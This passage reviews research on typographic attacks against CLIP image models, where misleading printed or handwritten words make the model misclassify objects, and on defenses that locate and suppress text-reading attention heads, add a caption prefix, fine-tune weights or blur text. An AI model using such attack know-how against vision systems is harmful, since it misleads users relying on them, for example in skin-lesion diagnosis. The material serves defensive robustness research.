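The score requires a direction u, but nobody knows in advance which direction in a head represents writing. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) obtains candidate directions by decomposing each head's weight matrices. Liu and colleagues draw them at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. A head in B/16 has 64 output dimensions, so they draw 1,024 directions per head.

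They compare this to a lottery in which a few tickets win. Let c be the unknown direction for writing, and split the value of patch j into a part along c and a remainder:

vⱼ = αⱼc + ξⱼ, so vⱼ · u = αⱼ(c · u) + ξⱼ · u

The first term of the product is the signal, and the second is interference from everything else in the patch. A random direction wins if the signal from the weakest text patch exceeds the largest interference from any patch by a margin τ. Liu and colleagues estimate the probability as

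p ≈ exp(−(‖ξ‖√(4 ln N) + τ√d)² / 2α²)

where ‖ξ‖ is the length of the longest remainder, α is the strength of writing in the weakest text patch, N is the number of tokens and d is the number of dimensions. To find at least one winner with probability P, one needs

K ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

random directions. For a B/16 model with 197 tokens and no margin, suppose that the interference is half as long as the signal. Then p is about 7%, and 41 directions give a 95% chance of a winner. If interference and signal are equally long, the formula gives about 116,000 directions. That is far too pessimistic, because the formula uses an upper limit for the interference instead of its typical size. A direct calculation puts the chance of a win at about 1 in 400 or better, so roughly 1,200 directions are enough.

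Liu and colleagues use this result to justify searching inside single heads. With no margin, the number of dimensions, d, drops out of the formula, so having fewer dimensions helps only indirectly, because a head's small output space has room for fewer features. The residual stream combines the output of all heads, which makes the interference vector longer, and the number of directions needed rises very quickly with that length.

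The lottery argument explains why some random directions should pick out writing. In the team's examples, one direction with a score of 0.90 produces maps concentrated on the lettering, while the map of a poorly aligned direction is diffuse. But a head's final score is the average over all its directions, most of which do not pick out writing.

The average has a simpler explanation. The gradient for patch j equals aⱼ(vⱼ − o) · u. Since u and −u are equally likely, it is positive half the time, and its typical size is proportional to

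aⱼ · ‖vⱼ − o‖

So the average score roughly measures how much attention the text patches get, multiplied by how far their values are from the head's output. This is better than measuring attention alone, because a head that attends to writing but copies nothing distinctive from it scores lower. But a head that copies the color of the sticky note can still score as high as one that copies the word.

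This also explains why the method is stable. Across four random seeds, the defended B/16 model's accuracy on each of the four attack sets stayed the same to one decimal place. The larger models varied more, mostly on the two smallest sets.

The search uses 1,280 pictures, 0.1% of ImageNet's training set, and needs no class labels. On a single A100 graphics processor, it takes 7.5 seconds for B/16 and 45.7 seconds for bigG/14.

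By default, the method selects every head whose score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. In H/14, it selects 15 heads. The last fifth of that model has 96 heads, and about 15 of them would exceed the threshold if the scores followed a normal distribution, so exceeding it is weak evidence that a head reads text.

### One dictionary per head

*Label-Free Localization* replaces the random directions with learned ones. Each head i gets its own encoder Wᵢ, which sees only that head's output xᵢ. A shared decoder then uses the features of all heads to predict what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream:

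z = σ(W₁x₁, …, Wₕxₕ), ō = W_dec z

The constant terms are left out. Training minimizes the squared difference between ō and the block's true output. In B/16, each head's 64 entries become 1,024 features, or 12,288 per layer, and σ keeps only the 128 most active.

Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to exactly one head. In an ordinary dictionary for the whole layer, one feature could respond both when one head detects a dog and when another detects the word "dog".

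The team computes the text attribution score as before, with a feature's encoder vector in place of u, and averages it over a head's features. Results from a single picture can be misleading. For one head in layer 11 of B/16, the strongest features were traced accurately to the word "pot" on a picture of a melon, but only partly to a neon sign reading "cauliflower". For a head in layer 10, the tracing was accurate for the neon sign but only partial for "pot".

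### The Clarity Score

The dictionary also makes it possible to search for text-reading heads without adding any text to pictures. For each feature, the researchers collect the images that activate it most and calculate how similar they are to one another:

clarity = average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of these images

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are CLIP's vectors for two of the images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* to estimate how easily a person could see the common theme in a neuron's top images.

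The Virginia researchers used it for another purpose. The top images of a feature for mallards all show mallards, so they have similar vectors and a high Clarity Score. A feature for writing may respond to a product label, a book cover, a watermark and an engraved plaque, which have little else in common, so its score is low. These are examples from B/16:

| Feature | Text attribution score | Clarity Score |
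|---|---|---|
| text feature, layer 10, head 7 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| text feature, layer 10, head 8 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| object feature, layer 10, head 4 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| object feature, layer 10, head 4 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The researchers chose these features for their extreme scores, so most features will be less clear-cut.

A low Clarity Score alone doesn't show that a feature responds to writing, because features for abstract themes or for several unrelated things also have low scores. Better evidence is that in all 29 late layers of the five models tested, heads with lower Clarity Scores tended to have higher text attribution scores. If the direction of each correlation were an independent coin toss, all 29 would come out this way about twice in a billion trials, though layers of the same model are not independent. In the earliest layers the team scored, the two measures were mostly unrelated.

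The absolute values depend on the encoder that compares the images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that pairs of ordinary pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in one CLIP model but 0.07 in DINOv3, which is trained on images alone. Accordingly, a closely related score was highest when CLIP compared the images, whichever model the features came from. This doesn't affect the ranking of heads within one model if it raises all scores about equally, but a fixed cutoff such as 0.3 isn't comparable across encoders.

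### How well the rankings predict the effect of a single head

To test the rankings, the Virginia researchers compared them with the gain in object accuracy from suppressing each late head on its own. They also trained ordinary dictionaries of the same size on all heads of a layer together, and assigned each feature to the head that contributed most to it. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and these gains:

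| Ranking | B/16 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, one dictionary per head | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text attribution, shared dictionary | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score, one dictionary per head | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score, shared dictionary | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The method in the third row ranks heads by how much of their gradient attribution falls on text, without learning any features. It does better than text attribution with either kind of dictionary. So learned directions don't improve the ranking when you can add text to pictures and know where it is. The Clarity Score does slightly better in B/16, but with only 24 heads, a difference between 0.71 and 0.65 could easily be chance. The two are tied in H/14.

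The per-head dictionary makes it possible to rank heads without added text. Separate encoders matter for the Clarity Score, whose correlation falls sharply with a shared dictionary. The dictionaries also provide features that people can inspect. For example, the top images for one text feature contained the similar-looking names "Tamron" and "Tabor", so the feature seems to respond to a particular spelling.

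In B/16, separate encoders leave 9% to 12% of the variation in the attention output unexplained, compared with 7% to 9% for the shared dictionary. Suppressing whole groups of heads chosen by text attribution also recovered about two points more accuracy when the groups came from the shared dictionary than when they came from the per-head dictionaries.

The Clarity Score doesn't need many images. With 1,000 ImageNet images, the correlation was already 0.55 in B/16 and 0.37 in H/14. The values in the table come from 50,000 images. Retraining the B/16 dictionaries with other random seeds gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.989.

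The rankings are still far from reliable in the larger model, H/14. In B/16, five of the six heads in the top quarter by effect were also in the top quarter by Clarity Score. In H/14, only 11 of 24 were, where chance would give six. This may be partly because the test understates a head's role if other heads pass on the same word.

The comparison also leaves out the typographic attention score, so these correlations don't show how much including the values improves a ranking. The Virginia researchers call attention-based rankings noisy, and the examples in which attention and attribution differ support that view. The comparison doesn't include random directions either, although the gradient ratio is probably closely related.

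### When the scoring images share a few words

The Clarity Score relies on the assumption that CLIP's vectors for two pictures won't be similar just because both contain writing. This holds when the words differ, but if both pictures contain the same word, CLIP reads it and gives them more similar vectors. A text feature whose top images all contain the word "taxi" can therefore look as coherent as one whose top images all show mallards.

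To see how much damage this does, the team added words to 2,500 scoring images and ranked the heads again. It also repeated each ranking with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The features and their top images stayed the same, and only the encoder that compared those images changed. The table again gives the correlation with single-head effects:

| Words on the scoring images | B/16, compared by CLIP | H/14, compared by CLIP | B/16, compared by DINOv2 | H/14, compared by DINOv2 |
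|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| one word on all images | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| set of 5 words | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| set of 100 words | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Using five words did the most harm. When every image carries the same word, the top images of object features also become more similar. With five words, the top images of a text feature can all share one word, while those of an object feature carry a mix.

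Even with 100 different words, 69% of the text features in the last layer of B/16 had the same word on at least half of their top ten images. The more a feature's top images shared a word, the higher its Clarity Score in CLIP (rank correlation 0.80 to 0.90). Adding a shape without text barely changed the ranking, so the words caused the problem.

An attacker can't exploit this directly, because the model's owner chooses the scoring images. It could still happen by accident, for example if the scoring images are stock photographs that each carry a watermark from one of a few agencies. DINOv2 avoids the collapse, but it predicts the effects slightly less well than CLIP on images without added words.

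A controlled experiment helps explain why the switch works. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, then looked for pairs of images that one encoder represented as similar and the other didn't. The pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or written text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colors or style. Since the architecture and images were the same, the difference must come from training with captions.

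But an encoder trained without captions can still respond to words in images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that image-only models trained mostly on pictures containing text did better on questions about text and charts than a CLIP model trained with captions on the full dataset.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, printed words on photographs and isolated each word's effect on the image vector. They then checked whether a country's capital was among the ten words, out of 1,560, closest to the country's name. It was for 60% of countries in the two largest DINOv3 models, 55% in a B-size CLIP and at most 2% in DINOv2. DINOv2 still registers the shape of words. For 35% to 44% of the words tested, its ten closest words included one that differed by a single letter. DINOv2 therefore probably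 works as a repair because writing has little effect on its image vectors, and a newer image-only encoder might bring the problem back.

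## Switching the heads off: procedures and gains in robustness

Researchers switch off the high-scoring heads to test whether typographic attacks depend on them. Hufe and colleagues do this head by head, in a procedure they call Dyslexify. Liu and colleagues simultaneously switch off every head whose score exceeds a threshold.

### The greedy search

Dyslexify sorts all heads by typographic attention score and starts with an empty set of heads to switch off. It then goes down the list. For each candidate, it switches off that head together with those already in the set, and measures accuracy on the ImageNet-100 training pictures with and without added words. Three rules decide what happens next:

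1. If accuracy on the attacked pictures doesn't rise, skip the head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
2. If it does rise, but clean accuracy is now at least one percentage point below that of the original model, stop without adding the head.
3. Otherwise add the head to the set and reset the count of skips.

Here is an invented example for a model that starts at 47.0% on attacked pictures and 75.0% on clean ones:

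| Candidate | Attacked pictures | Clean pictures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 52.0% | 74.9% | add |
| Head B | 51.8% | 74.9% | skip |
| Head C | 58.0% | 74.6% | add |
| Head D | 60.0% | 73.8% | stop |

The search ends with heads A and C. It stops before testing the next head on the list, which might have helped without doing any harm. It also never retests a skipped head. If two heads both pass on the word and either one is enough to fool the model, switching off just one of them changes nothing, so the search skips both.

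The resulting sets are small:

| Model | Heads switched off | Published total | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 144 | 5.6% |
| L | 29 | 288 | 10.1% |
| H | 24 | 384 | 6.2% |
| g | 29 | 480 | 6.0% |
| bigG | 26 | 576 | 4.5% |

The totals for the four larger models look wrong. Each equals the number of layers times 12, but these models have 16 heads per layer. With the correct totals, the shares would be 7.6% for L, 4.7% for H, 4.5% for g and 3.4% for bigG. The error may be only in the table, but if the search itself covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the heads.

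Switching a head off here means setting only its contribution to the class token to zero:

new class token = old class token + sum of the outputs of all heads outside the set

The head still writes to the patch tokens, so information about the word stays there, and a later head outside the set can move it to the class token. Later layers receive the altered class token, which they do not in Gandelsman and colleagues' mean-ablation.

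### Moving attention to the class token

Attention reweighting is a gentler intervention. It fixes the share of attention that the class token gives to itself at a chosen value α and shrinks or stretches the rest to fit:

a′ for the class token = α

a′ⱼ for patch j = (1 − α) · aⱼ / (sum of a over all patches)

Suppose that a head gives 20% of its attention to the class token, 60% to a note and 20% to the other patches. With α = 0.6, the note gets 30% and the other patches get 10%. With α = 1, neither the note nor the other patches get any attention. With α = 0, the note gets 75%, up from 60% in the original model.

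Hufe and colleagues applied this to the heads that their search had selected, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On ImageNet-100-typo, higher values weakened the attacks and lower values strengthened them. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the formula and the main text agree with each other.)

At low values of α, the heads attend more to the patches and the attacks get stronger. Damage to the model could explain why switching the heads off reduces the influence of writing, but it would not explain this result. The heads must be copying something from the patches that favors the written word.

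*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* repeated the sweep with heads chosen by its own method. Object accuracy on attacked images, averaged over five model sizes, rose steadily with α and was highest at α = 1. Both Virginia papers therefore use α = 1 for CLIP.

Even at α = 1, reweighting differs slightly from zeroing, because the head still adds the class token's own value vector. If the class token serves as the head's attention sink, this vector is close to what the head would add for an image without text.

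### Gains on photographs

Dyslexify raised object accuracy for every model on all three sets of photographs:

| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 56.3% → 68.3% | 53.9% → 85.0% | 58.2% → 72.7% |
| L | 54.4% → 71.0% | 50.6% → 60.6% | 61.8% → 76.4% |
| H | 53.1% → 68.3% | 45.6% → 72.2% | 49.1% → 70.9% |
| g | 50.0% → 62.0% | 57.8% → 67.2% | 55.5% → 71.8% |
| bigG | 61.0% → 72.9% | 48.3% → 68.3% | 47.3% → 69.1% |

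The search used words printed in three computer fonts, while these photographs show handwritten notes and tags, so the selected heads matter for more than one style of lettering. They also matter for other categories, since switching them off raised accuracy by 20 to 29 points on pictures of food with the name of a wrong dish printed on them.

Dyslexify undoes only part of an attack's effect. On ImageNet-100-typo, the added words lowered the models' accuracy by 23 to 37 points compared with the same pictures without them. Dyslexify recovered 60% of this loss in g and 72% to 73% in the other four models.

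Liu and colleagues applied reweighting to the heads that they had selected with random directions. Their results also include the text confusion rate, in the columns marked "word":

| Model | RTA-100, object | RTA-100, word | Disentangling, object | Disentangling, word | PAINT, object | PAINT, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 56.3% → 68.7% | 30.8% → 12.6% | 52.2% → 88.3% | 44.4% → 11.7% | 60.2% → 73.8% | 33.0% → 16.5% |
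| L/14 | 54.6% → 68.9% | 39.0% → 21.2% | 51.7% → 68.3% | 47.8% → 31.1% | 61.2% → 68.9% | 33.0% → 22.3% |
| H/14 | 53.4% → 76.2% | 42.0% → 14.4% | 46.1% → 82.2% | 53.3% → 17.2% | 49.5% → 75.7% | 46.6% → 14.6% |
| g/14 | 50.3% → 68.8% | 45.8% → 23.4% | 58.3% → 81.7% | 41.1% → 17.8% | 53.4% → 75.7% | 39.8% → 18.4% |
| bigG/14 | 61.0% → 75.7% | 32.5% → 15.3% | 48.3% → 72.8% | 51.1% → 26.7% | 49.5% → 79.6% | 38.8% → 10.7% |

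On RTA-100, H/14 gave the written word as its answer for 42.0% of images before the intervention and 14.4% afterwards, a fall of 27.6 points. But removing the word's influence doesn't guarantee that the model recognizes the object. Object accuracy rose by only 22.8 points, because the share of images labeled as neither the word nor the object rose from 4.6% to 9.4%.

On IN-100-Text, the text confusion rate fell from 31–37% to 7–13%, and object accuracy rose by 17–23 percentage points.

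A few heads account for much of the gain. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold for H/14 from one standard deviation above the layer's average to two, only four heads remained. Suppressing those four raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, compared with 76.3% for the usual 15 heads. Lowering the threshold to half a standard deviation added nine more heads but did not improve accuracy further (75.9%).

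*Label-Free Localization* gives confidence intervals for similar interventions. With heads chosen by text attribution, H/14 gained 22.2 points on RTA-100, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 25.0. L/14 gained 4.5 points on the 110 PAINT photographs, but the interval ran from −4.5 to 13.6, so this gain could be chance. With heads chosen by Clarity Score, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and attack set showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, with L/14 on PAINT again the exception.

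### Repeating the search

Hufe and colleagues reported that a much smaller random sample of the training pictures yields nearly the same heads and similar gains. Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify with about 1,280 ImageNet pictures as the basis for the attention scores and got noticeably different results for some models. A second rerun appears in *Label-Free Localization*, which used the published code. The differences are largest on Disentangling:

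| Model | Reported | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 85.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| L | 60.6% | 68.9% | 60.6% |
| H | 72.2% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| g | 67.2% | 75.6% | 64.4% |
| bigG | 68.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

For H, the reported score was 72.2%, but a rerun gave 53.9%, a difference of 33 photographs. The original model scored about 46%, so most of the reported improvement disappears in that rerun. However, g scored higher in the first rerun than reported. On RTA-100, which has 1,000 images, every rerun is within 5.4 points of the reported score.

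One likely cause is that a small change in measured accuracy can determine whether the search adds a head or stops, and each later step depends on the earlier ones. The first rerun also used less data than Hufe and colleagues did. Both reruns come from the same group at Virginia, which was presenting competing methods, so they are not a neutral test. Hufe and colleagues have released their modified models, so others can test them without repeating the search.

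Differences in the number of test images also complicate comparisons on Disentangling. The unmodified B/16 scores 52.2% in Liu and colleagues' paper and 46.2% in *Label-Free Localization*. These percentages fit 94 correct answers on 180 images and 74 on 160. The set has 20 objects and eight attack words, which makes 160 combinations, so the other 20 images are probably photographs of the objects without a misleading note. The unmodified B/16 would then have named all 20 correctly. If so, scores based on 180 images slightly overstate accuracy under attack. *Label-Free Localization* scores its own method on 160 images but lists results for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix that fit 180, which gives those two methods a small advantage.

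### Changing the captions instead

Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds an invented word to every caption, directly before the class name. Training adjusts only the vector that represents this word. Without the prefix, CLIP matches a picture of a dog with a "mouse" tag to the caption "a photo of a mouse". Adding the prefix before "mouse" is meant to prevent this match.

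The training pictures come in pairs, one clean and one with a wrong class name printed on it. For each pair, the loss is

L = L_defense + 3 · L_identity

L_defense is the usual classification error on the attacked picture when the captions contain the prefix. L_identity measures how much the prefix changes the probabilities on the clean picture. Removing L_identity lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 60.9% to 55.4%.

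In OpenAI's B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy on the three sets of attacked photographs from 46.8% to 64.5%. Placing it at the end of the caption raised accuracy to only 55.7%, and using three invented words instead of one raised it to only 48.1%.

The prefix doesn't depend on the image encoder's weights, so it also works in systems that use a modified encoder. Azuma and Matsui inserted it into RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder started out as CLIP's. They tested the detector on COCO images with misleading words printed on the objects, and gave it the true object boundaries. The prefix raised its score from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with 65.5 on images without added words.

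Hufe and colleagues trained a prefix for their L model and compared it with Dyslexify. Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%), but on Disentangling the prefix reached 82.8% and Dyslexify only 60.6%. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on all five sizes. These are the average object accuracies:

| Defense | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text |
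|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, first rerun | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Dyslexify, as reported | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | not tested |
| Heads ranked with random directions | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

The averages don't show how strongly the results depend on model size. On Disentangling, Defense-Prefix scored 84.4% with B/16 but only 50.0% with bigG/14, barely above the undefended model's 48.3%. Suppressing heads kept most of its benefit in the larger models. With L/14, however, Defense-Prefix beat Liu and colleagues' method on both Disentangling and PAINT.

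The methods also differ in computing time. With the full ImageNet-100 training set and an H200 graphics processor, Dyslexify took about 1 hour for B, compared with 4 hours for Defense-Prefix. Both took about 6.5 hours for L, while for H Dyslexify took 6.7 hours and Defense-Prefix took 11. Dyslexify is slow for a method without training because it has to process the pictures again for each candidate head. Liu and colleagues' scoring takes less than a minute even for bigG/14, since it doesn't test the heads one at a time. None of the three methods noticeably slows the model afterwards.

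### Fine-tuning and mixing the weights

PAINT, the method in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changes the whole image encoder. Its developers first fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of scenes with wrong class names printed on them. Fine-tuning on a narrow task tends to harm other abilities, so they then mixed the new weights with the old ones:

θ_patched = (1 − m) · θ_original + m · θ_fine-tuned

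The value of m, between 0 and 1, was chosen to maximize average accuracy on held-out images from both ImageNet and the attack task. Changing m requires no retraining.

In OpenAI's L/14, this raised accuracy on the 110 PAINT photographs by 41 points, although training had included neither handwriting nor the objects in the test. Dyslexify gained only 15 points on the same photographs with an L model, but the two L models had different training data. PAINT helped larger models more than smaller ones. When Azuma and Matsui applied it to B/32, with m = 0.35, accuracy on these photographs rose only from 50.0% to 58.2%.

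Their version of PAINT did better than Defense-Prefix on printed words (49.9% against 44.2%, averaged over ten datasets) but worse on the three sets of photographs (55.0% against 64.5%), so fine-tuning a small model may teach it to ignore text with a particular look. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their methods with PAINT, so their results don't show whether suppressing heads works better than fine-tuning in a large model.

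All these defenses require some access to the system. *QuISE* (2026) notes that PAINT and Dyslexify need the model's weights or internal components, while Defense-Prefix needs a list of class names to put the prefix in front of. That rules them out for chatbots available only as a service. QuISE instead finds the text in the picture that influences the answer and replaces it with unrelated words in two different ways. It changes the original answer only if the answers to the two edited pictures agree.

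### Blurring the text

A simpler way to edit the picture is to make the writing illegible. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues tested this with PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program. Its detector marks the regions that contain writing, and a strong blur then covers only those regions. On ImageNet-100-typo, object accuracy was:

| Model | No defense | Dyslexify | Blurring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
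| B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| g | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% |

Blurring beat Dyslexify at every size, by 2 to 11 points, and barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. Adding Dyslexify to blurring brought no real improvement.

Hufe and colleagues replied that blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify modifies the model once and adds no computation afterwards. This difference matters for anyone who processes millions of images. The researchers also argued that blurring reveals nothing about how the model works. That is a reason to study the heads, but not to prefer switching them off as a defense.

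The test probably overstates how well blurring works, because large printed words in common fonts are easy to detect. A detector could miss handwriting or stylized lettering, and Hufe and colleagues reported no blurring results for the three sets of photographs. Still, on this evidence, blurring is the stronger defense when the writing is easy to find and running a detector is practical.

### Skin lesions

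Hufe and colleagues also tested the defense on the skin-lesion model WhyLesionCLIP, which is a version of L. They printed wrong diagnoses on the images and ran the search again, this time with the skin-lesion collection ISIC2019 in place of ImageNet-100. Accuracy on four datasets was:

| Dataset | No added text | Added text | Added text, with Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
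| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On ISIC2019, the model chose only between benign and malignant, so the attack reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Dyslexify recovered 88% of the lost accuracy on the Melanoma set but only 31% on HAM10k, where the model chose among seven diagnoses.

The results show that the procedure can work on a specialized model, not just on everyday objects. They are weaker evidence that the selected heads carry over to new medical images, because ISIC2019 includes pictures from HAM10k and BCN20k. For those two datasets, the search may have already used some of the test images.

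## What the ablation costs, and where it does not reach

Most tests of side effects measure how accurately CLIP names objects in photographs without added text, and switching off text-reading heads lowers that accuracy only slightly. But the same models get much worse at reading, and chatbots that take their visual input from patch tokens gain almost no protection from misleading text in images.

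### Naming objects in ordinary pictures

This table shows how each defense changed accuracy on ImageNet-100 without added words, in percentage points:

| Defense | B | L | H | g | bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Dyslexify, as reported | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Heads ranked with random directions | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
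| Heads ranked by text attribution | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Heads ranked by Clarity Score | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −3.3 |

Most of these changes are too small to matter, and some could be chance. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* gives 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows, and only three of the ten exclude zero. The clear exception is bigG/14 with heads chosen by Clarity Score, which lost 3.3 points (interval 2.6 to 4.0). The loss of up to 1% reported in the paper's abstract is an average over the five models.

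The Virginia researchers also overstate how much Dyslexify lowers scores. Both of their papers list an average loss of 0.5 points, which the researchers calculated by subtracting Dyslexify's reported scores from their own measurements of the unmodified models. Against the baselines that Hufe and colleagues measured, the average loss is 0.2 points.

ImageNet-100 is an easy test for Dyslexify because the search used training pictures from the same dataset and stopped before accuracy on them had fallen by one point. Hufe and colleagues therefore also tested Food-101, with 101 kinds of food, and FGVC-Aircraft, with 100 aircraft variants, neither of which the search had used. Four of the five models stayed within one point of their original accuracy on both. The L model lost 1.17 points on Food-101 and 1.74 on Aircraft. It had originally named only 36.4% of the aircraft correctly, so it lost about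 one in 21 of its correct answers. Lettering on the aircraft may have helped the original model, but nobody has tested this. With Defense-Prefix, the same model lost more on Aircraft (3.42 points) but less on Food-101 (0.65 points).

Switching heads off can even improve accuracy on images without added text. Dyslexify did so for the skin-lesion model on three of four datasets. On HAM10k, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, though the cause is unclear.

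The loss also depends on how many heads are switched off. Liu and colleagues varied their threshold for H/14, which classifies 83.8% of clean pictures correctly when unmodified. Accuracy was 83.9% with four heads off, 83.3% with 15, and 83.2% with 24. Switching off just four heads provides more than half of the gain on RTA-100, so much of the protection comes without a measurable loss in object recognition.

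### Switching heads off only for some pictures

The interventions so far suppress the same heads for every picture, including pictures without any writing. *Label-Free Localization* also tests a version that decides separately for each picture, which its authors call gating. It measures the length of the vector that a head is about to add to the class token:

φ(x) = ‖(Σₜ aₜvₜ) W‖

The sum in parentheses is the head's weighted average of values, and W is the matrix that maps it to the residual stream. The researchers first compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this length over clean pictures. The model then suppresses the head for picture x only if

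(φ(x) − μ) / σ > θ

where θ is a threshold. As an invented example, take a head with μ = 4, σ = 1 and θ = 0.5. If a picture of a plain mug gives φ = 3.8, the head works as usual. If a note on the mug raises φ to 6, the result is 2, and the model moves all of the head's attention onto the class token.

For bigG/14 with heads chosen by Clarity Score, gating reduced the clean loss from 3.3 points to 0.4. Across all five models, gating reduced the average loss from 1.0 to 0.2 points for heads chosen by Clarity Score and from 0.4 to 0.3 for heads chosen by text attribution.

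However, gating also reduces robustness somewhat. With heads chosen by Clarity Score, it lowered average object accuracy from 69.9% to 67.7% on RTA-100 and from 82.4% to 76.8% on Disentangling. An alternative for bigG/14 is to ablate heads chosen by text attribution, without gating. The model then lost only 0.7 points, and its accuracy on RTA-100 was 75.8%, compared with 70.6% for the gated Clarity Score heads. On Disentangling, however, the gated heads did better (74.4% against 66.9%).

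The paper's statement that clean pictures rarely trigger the gate is doubtful for the lowest thresholds. The researchers chose θ for each model to maximize accuracy under attack, and the values ranged from 0.25 to 1.5, with 0.25 chosen in four of ten cases. If a head's output length followed a normal distribution, it would exceed a threshold of 0.25 on 40% of clean pictures, compared with 7% for a threshold of 1.5.

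On the full set of clean test pictures, at least two of the ten gated versions still had a loss that the researchers could distinguish from zero: g/14 with text attribution (0.5 points) and bigG/14 with Clarity Score (0.4 points). On half of those pictures, no version had such a loss.

More importantly, a strong response from a head triggers the gate whether or not the writing is misleading. A street sign that the user wants CLIP to read can trigger it just as an attack can. Gating therefore mainly protects accuracy on pictures without writing.

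The researchers also tried to block only the patches with writing, which they looked for using a single average direction for writing in each head. This did not restore accuracy under attack. Many features in these heads respond to particular words, so their average is a poor marker of writing.

### Reading words

Clean accuracy on object photographs doesn't measure how much reading ability a defense removes. A photograph of a mug, for example, has the same correct label whether or not the model can read what is printed on it.

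Hufe and colleagues measured this on IIIT5K, a benchmark of pictures that each show a single word. For each picture, CLIP had to choose the right word from a list of candidates, called a lexicon. In the benchmark's standard setup, the small lexicon has 50 words and the medium one has 1,000. Dyslexify changed accuracy as follows:

| Model | Small lexicon (50 words) | Medium lexicon (1,000 words) |
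|---|---|---|
| B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 29.2% → 11.4% |
| L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 35.8% → 15.3% |
| H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 35.0% → 26.4% |
| g | 65.1% → 51.4% | 37.3% → 27.3% |
| bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 45.1% → 29.4% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 0.1% |

Dyslexify lowers reading accuracy by roughly 8 to 30 percentage points. With the small lexicon, B lost more than half of its correct answers and H about a fifth. All five models still read far better than chance.

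Clean accuracy can be misleading. The L model lost 0.2 points on ImageNet-100 but 30.3 points on the small lexicon, which is a substantial side effect if reading counts as one of CLIP's abilities.

Models that gain similar robustness can lose different amounts of reading ability. On ImageNet-100-typo, Dyslexify raised object accuracy by about 20 points in L and 21 points in H. In reading with the small lexicon, L lost 30 points and H lost 12. The number of heads switched off doesn't explain the difference between models either, since B lost about as much as L, with eight heads switched off in B and 29 in L.

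Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read text. That could be true of a skin-lesion classifier, but it is less likely for image search, where a user may want to find a product by the name on its package.

*Label-Free Localization* acknowledges that suppressing the heads chosen by the Virginia methods impairs legitimate reading, but it leaves the measurement to future work, so the size of the loss is unknown. Its interventions recover more object accuracy on average than Dyslexify does, but the difference between L and H shows that one can't infer the reading loss from the gain in object accuracy.

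### Computing time and memory

The best-supported part of the claim is that the ablation takes little compute. Dyslexify's search takes hours and Liu and colleagues' scoring takes less than a minute, while training Defense-Prefix usually takes longer than either.

These differences follow from what each method computes. Training Defense-Prefix sends the training pictures through the encoder in several rounds, and each round includes a backward pass to compute gradients. Dyslexify needs no backward passes. In the worst case, its number of forward passes is

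layers × heads per layer × pictures

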